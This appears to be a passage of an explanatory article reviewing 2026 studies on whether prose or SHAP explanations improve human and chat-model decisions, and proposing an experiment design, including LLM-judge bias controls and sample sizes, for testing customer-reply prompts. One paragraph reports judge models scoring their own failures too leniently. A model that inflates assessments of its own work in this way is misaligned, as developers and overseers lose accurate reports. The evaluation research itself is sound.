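Even accurate reasons might not help the person who reads them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 320 people. Each participant judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. They all saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw nothing else, and the others also got a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

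GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions rather than a classifier's scores. The experiment is therefore less direct evidence about SHAP narratives, but it does isolate the effect of adding prose reasons to a bare prediction.

The explanations did not detectably improve people's accuracy. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but found no significant effect. The explanations did affect how often people followed GPT-4o, and the increase was statistically significant for the neutral ones. Extreme persuasion seems to have worked less well, perhaps because people found it off-putting.

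People followed GPT-4o more often when it gave an explanation, but their accuracy did not detectably improve, even though GPT-4o was right about 70 per cent of the time. An exploratory analysis suggests why. With only the prediction, people followed GPT-4o noticeably more when it was right than when it was wrong. With an explanation, they also followed its wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the one for correct predictions. With a system this accurate, accuracy would stay exactly level only if reliance rose more than twice as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. The actual difference may have been smaller, and accuracy may have risen too little for the experiment to detect.

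Of the 80 people who saw only predictions, 24 did better than GPT-4o. The number was 25 among people who saw neutral explanations, 18 among those who saw mildly persuasive ones and 19 among those who saw extremely persuasive ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The other experiment from May 2026 did use narratives of SHAP scores, but its readers were chat models. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stand in for people who must decide how far to trust a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use. That makes it weak evidence about people but quite relevant to a chat model that reads reasons in its prompt. The readers always had the forecast and the data behind it, and usually the SHAP scores as well. The table shows how often they were right, in per cent:

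| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0 | 15.0 |

In the third task, the narratives accompanied only the five earlier weeks. None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The results were also noisy. A further experiment repeated the first task with what appears to be the same information, but accuracy with narratives was 47.9 per cent rather than 39.2 per cent.

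That further experiment also gave the readers narratives about the wrong week. Accuracy was 45.0 per cent with no narrative, 47.9 with the right one and 45.8 with the wrong one. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, in the same order. The increase in confidence with the wrong narrative fell just short of statistical significance, but it did not differ significantly from the increase with the right one. Text of any kind may have made the readers a little more confident.

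The last row of the table shows the clearest result. Lukassen and colleagues created unreliable forecasts by changing the record of earlier weeks so that the household seemed to use far too little electricity in winter or too much in summer. They then recalculated the forecast and its SHAP scores, and had a chat model narrate them. The narratives described the new scores as if nothing were wrong, and readers became half as likely to notice the problem. Readers also accepted slightly more of the good forecasts, so the narratives seem to have partly made them more willing to call any forecast reliable. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, but they did not test one.

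## What would a fair comparison look like?

A developer would need fairly few resources to find out whether a classifier improves a chat model's replies. Published studies have tried most of the parts of a good experiment, but nobody seems to have combined them to test replies to customers.

### Five more prompts

Even with many more reviews, a win for label plus reasons among Shen's three conditions would have several possible explanations. Each extra condition below tests one of them, using the invented restaurant review about the late table. If label plus reasons produces better replies than an extra condition, the explanation beside that condition does not explain the win.

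| Extra condition | What the prompt adds to the review | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons without the label | Its key words are "service" and "waiter". | The key words do all the work. |
| Reasons from another message | This is an influential negative review. Its key words are "parking" and "dessert". | Any explanation makes the model take more care, even an irrelevant one. |
| Wrong label with fitting reasons | This is a negative review that few people will find helpful. Its key words are "seven" and "prices". | Any label would do, whether or not it is right. |
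| Random words of equal length | This is an influential negative review. Its key words are "table" and "asked". | Naming any two words from the review would do, or the longer prompt helps by itself. |
| Plain instruction | Apologise and address the main complaint. | The label and key words only hint at an instruction. |

The random words should come from the review itself, with a new draw for each reply, because a single draw might include "waited" by luck. Reasons from another message should come from a review with the same label, so that only the match between reasons and review changes. When Dhaini and colleagues used this control, swapping the reasons between solved examples, most of the gain on their sarcasm test surprisingly remained.

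The explanation for the wrong label needs to list the words that count most towards the wrong category. If the prompt labelled the review unimportant but listed its strongest complaints, the chat model might detect the contradiction, and the test would then no longer show what happens when a classifier makes an ordinary mistake.

The plain instruction is probably the hardest condition to beat. It costs nothing, and it states openly what the label may only imply.

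Adding reasons without the label also makes it possible to check whether the two depend on each other. If $Y$ is the average score of the replies in each condition, the interaction is

$$(Y_{\text{label+reasons}}-Y_{\text{label}})-(Y_{\text{reasons}}-Y_{\text{none}})$$

Suppose the replies address 30 per cent of customers' complaints with no context, 35 with the label, 50 with the reasons and 55 with both. The reasons then add 20 points whether or not the label is there, so the interaction is zero, and a developer could drop the label and lose only 5 points. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write empathetic replies under all four of these conditions, but GPT-4 compared the other three only with the full version, so its judgments can't be used to calculate the interaction.

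### An experiment that varied each part of the prompt

The best recent template for this kind of design is a classification study, *Much Ado about Prompting*. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) turned the written instructions that economists had given to human annotators into prompts for GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.5 397B and a smaller model from each family. The models had to decide whether a player's message in an economic game contained a promise, or how many steps of strategic reasoning it showed.

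Çelebi and Penczynski divided the instructions into definitions of the categories, a description of the game, the underlying theory and worked examples. They gave the definitions either in full or as one sentence. They gave the description and the theory each in full, at roughly half or a quarter of the full length, or not at all. Combining these versions produced 32 prompts for each of the two strategic tasks. The promise task had no theory, so it needed only eight. They then added the worked examples to the longest and shortest prompts.

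Their main finding is that the information in the prompt matters far more than its formatting or wording. With the full instructions and examples, GPT 5.4 agreed with the human annotators on 82 to 88 per cent of messages, depending on the task. The benefit varied a lot. Without examples, replacing the barest prompt with the full text raised GPT 5.4's accuracy from 47.4 to 81.3 per cent on strategy in a voting game, but only from 73.2 to 74.2 per cent on promises, which it could already identify fairly well.

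The results for the examples show why it helps to vary the parts separately:

| Task | Points gained from examples, barest prompt | Points gained from examples, full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | 16.6 | 14.0 |
| Strategy in a voting game | 37.4 | 2.6 |
| Strategy in coordination games | 20.4 | 0.7 |

On the strategic tasks, the examples and the full text largely substituted for each other. Key words and a plain instruction might do the same. If so, a test that adds key words only to a bare request for a reply could show a large benefit that disappears for any restaurant with a decent prompt. The developer should also test the label and reasons together with the plain instruction, which brings the total to nine conditions.

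Çelebi and Penczynski also controlled for length by expanding the instructions with relevant detail, and separately with the same amount of irrelevant text. Neither change significantly affected GPT 5.4, but both affected the smaller models when they had no examples. So prompt length alone probably wouldn't explain much on a leading model. But their task was classifying messages, which has right answers, and the tone of a reply may be easier to shift.

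### Tone, specificity and parroting

To compare tone, people should read the review and the reply without seeing the prompt, and score apology, warmth and defensiveness separately. An overall score could hide the fact that a reply apologises more but sounds colder. A tone classifier would be cheaper, but the developer must first test it on replies that people have rated. It should also be a different model from the one that supplied the labels, or the same quirks could affect both the prompt and the score.

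Wang and Ge's human evaluation of hotel replies is a good template for blind ratings. For each review, three experienced hotel guests saw two anonymous replies in random order. They judged separately how well each reply dealt with unfair outcomes, unfair procedures and unfair treatment by staff, and then which was better overall. The raters were reasonably consistent on every question, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of consistency) above the usual threshold of 0.7.

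Specificity is easier to measure. Before anyone generates a reply, two people list the complaints in each review. A reply's score is the share of those complaints it addresses. The invented review has three: the forty-minute wait, the shrug, and poor service for the price. A reply that apologises for the wait and the waiter's manner scores two out of three, and one that only regrets a "disappointing experience" scores zero.

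A complaint should count as addressed only if the reply responds to the event itself. If mentioning the topic were enough, ChatGPT's promise about the waiter would count as addressing the Chengdu customer's complaint. Whether the reply addresses the main complaint should be recorded separately.

Parroting means repeating a reason from the prompt that isn't true of the message. To measure it, the developer plants a false key word, such as "soup" in a review that mentions no food, and counts how many replies apologise for the soup. Some false reasons might turn up anyway, so the measure needs a baseline:

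$$\text{parroting}=P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{not planted})$$

If 40 per cent of replies mention slow drinks when the prompt lists "drinks", and 5 per cent do so when it doesn't, the parroting rate is 35 percentage points. Planting both absurd and plausible reasons makes sense because the chat models that narrated false SHAP tables were more likely to correct claims that defied common sense. The condition with reasons from another message can also test for parroting, because its key words are already wrong for the review.

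A program can search the replies for the planted word, but it would miss a reply that says "your starter" when the word was "soup". It would also miss invented facts that nobody planted, such as a claim that the restaurant has retrained its staff. In Wang and Ge's check for invented facts, annotators listed every objective fact in a reply that neither appeared in the review nor followed from it, and could search the web when unsure. Annotating replies this way is slow, but a sample may be enough.

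### Using a chat model as the judge

Comparing hundreds of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often use chat models as judges. These judges can favour a reply for its length, position or style, though some older findings about these biases no longer hold for the newest models.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge summaries of news articles. When a judge chose a winner, it picked the longer summary 74 per cent of the time, although the summaries differed by only about 14 words on average. The researchers then had a program count the words in each draft and send it back for revision until it came within 10 per cent of a target. With lengths nearly equal, the longer summary won 57 per cent of the time.

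Asking the models for a length wasn't enough, since only 7 to 60 per cent of first drafts, depending on the model, came within the target range. Shen's two-sentence limit had the same weakness, because one reply could still be twice as long as another. A developer could use Zarei and colleagues' word counter on replies to customers, so that no reply addresses more complaints just because it is longer.

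Newer judges may have the opposite bias, and comparing texts of equal length protects against both. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five models released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five newer models penalized it.

Their measure is useful because it separates bias from chance. They counted how often the verdict changed when they altered something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, and subtracted how often it changed when they sent the identical prompt again. By this measure, swapping the order changed 37 and 21 per cent of verdicts for the two older models, and at most 6 per cent for the newer ones.

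Presentation order remains a serious problem with small or older judges. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models from about 2024 reversed 55.4 per cent of their verdicts when the replies swapped places. Independent random errors can't produce a rate above 50 per cent, so the judges must have been influenced by position to some extent. Zarei and colleagues found reversal rates of 24 to 53 per cent when judges had to choose a winner, and the judges usually favoured the summary next to the article.

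The simplest safeguard is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the two verdicts agree. Zarei and colleagues also let judges answer "equal" and had them write an analysis of each summary before comparing. Together, these two changes reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent when judges scored separate qualities such as fluency. Offering "equal" without the analysis sometimes increased disagreements.

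Emotional tone is a greater concern here because the label may change a reply's tone. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote correct answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and this still swayed the 2026 judges, though the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. A judge might score a reply differently for specificity just because it sounds more apologetic. Having the judge check one complaint at a time, with a yes or no for each, should reduce this effect.

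Yes-or-no questions don't remove every bias, however. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that models were often too lenient about their own failures even when a program could check the answer. On a benchmark of medical conversations, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and questions about communication were more vulnerable than questions about accuracy. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

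Judges can also favour replies from related models. Awuni and colleagues held the replies constant, comparing the support a model's replies received from a judge in the model's own family with the support they received from the other judges. Judges in all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The alternative of comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look very biased, mainly because Qwen wrote better replies.

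If one chat model writes the replies in every condition, favouritism towards that model should mostly cancel out, but a preference for predictable text may not. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges had this preference, and that it accounted for much of the family effect. A stock apology is very predictable, so a judge might prefer it to a reply about the waiter's shrug and underestimate the benefit of good reasons. Nobody seems to have tested this on replies to customers, which is one more reason to check the judge against people.

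Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two of the human annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. The model judges matched them on 57.1 per cent of those 266, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 42.1 per cent.

### How many comparisons?

Suppose that raters truly prefer the replies with reasons 60 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. The developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, where the null hypothesis is an even split. The number of untied comparisons needed is approximately

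$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx194$$

Here 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The denominator is the difference to detect, so smaller differences require far more comparisons. Detecting a preference of 55 to 45 takes about 783 comparisons, and detecting one of 70 to 30 takes only 47. With 100 untied comparisons, the developer would detect a 60 to 40 preference only about half the time.

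Ties increase the number of pairs needed. Under Zarei and colleagues' most consistent procedure, the same summary won in both orders in only 9 to 29 per cent of pairs, because the judges so often answered "equal". At those rates, getting 194 clear winners would take roughly 670 to 2,200 pairs. Replies written under different prompts may differ more than those summaries did, so the actual number is probably lower. Lukassen and colleagues' most expensive 2026 judge cost $7.28 per 1,000 judgments, so judging even 2,200 pairs in both orders would cost only about $32, plus the cost of any written analysis.

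The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If all 194 came from one review, the result would show how the chat model answers that review and little about any other. Using several replies to each of several reviews is better, but replies to the same review tend to produce similar results. If $R$ is the number of comparisons per review and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same review, then $n$ comparisons are worth about

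$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.2$, ten comparisons for each of 20 reviews make 200, but they are equivalent to only about 71 independent ones. Three for each of 91 reviews make 273, equivalent to 195 independent ones, which is just enough for the 60 to 40 case. Awuni and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling whole prompts when they calculated the uncertainty in their main result, so that thousands of judgments on fewer than 200 prompts didn't look more conclusive than they were.

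By this formula, one reply per condition for each of 194 reviews would be the most efficient way to estimate the average effect. But the developer couldn't tell whether the key words had failed on a particular review or the chat model had happened to write a poor reply. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8 to 12 per cent of classifications changed between runs of the same prompt, even at the temperature setting meant to remove randomness. Free text probably varies more. With repeated replies, the developer can see how much of the variation is chance, and so whether the reasons help with some kinds of complaint and not others.

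Nine conditions allow 36 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5 per cent level one or two would probably look significant even if all the prompts worked equally well. The developer should choose a few in advance, such as label plus reasons against label only, random words and the plain instruction. A stricter threshold also helps, such as the 0.1 per cent that Çelebi and Penczynski used, though it would raise the 194 comparisons to about 424. It's also worth setting some reviews aside while adjusting the prompts, as Awuni and colleagues did with about a third of theirs, and using those for the final test.
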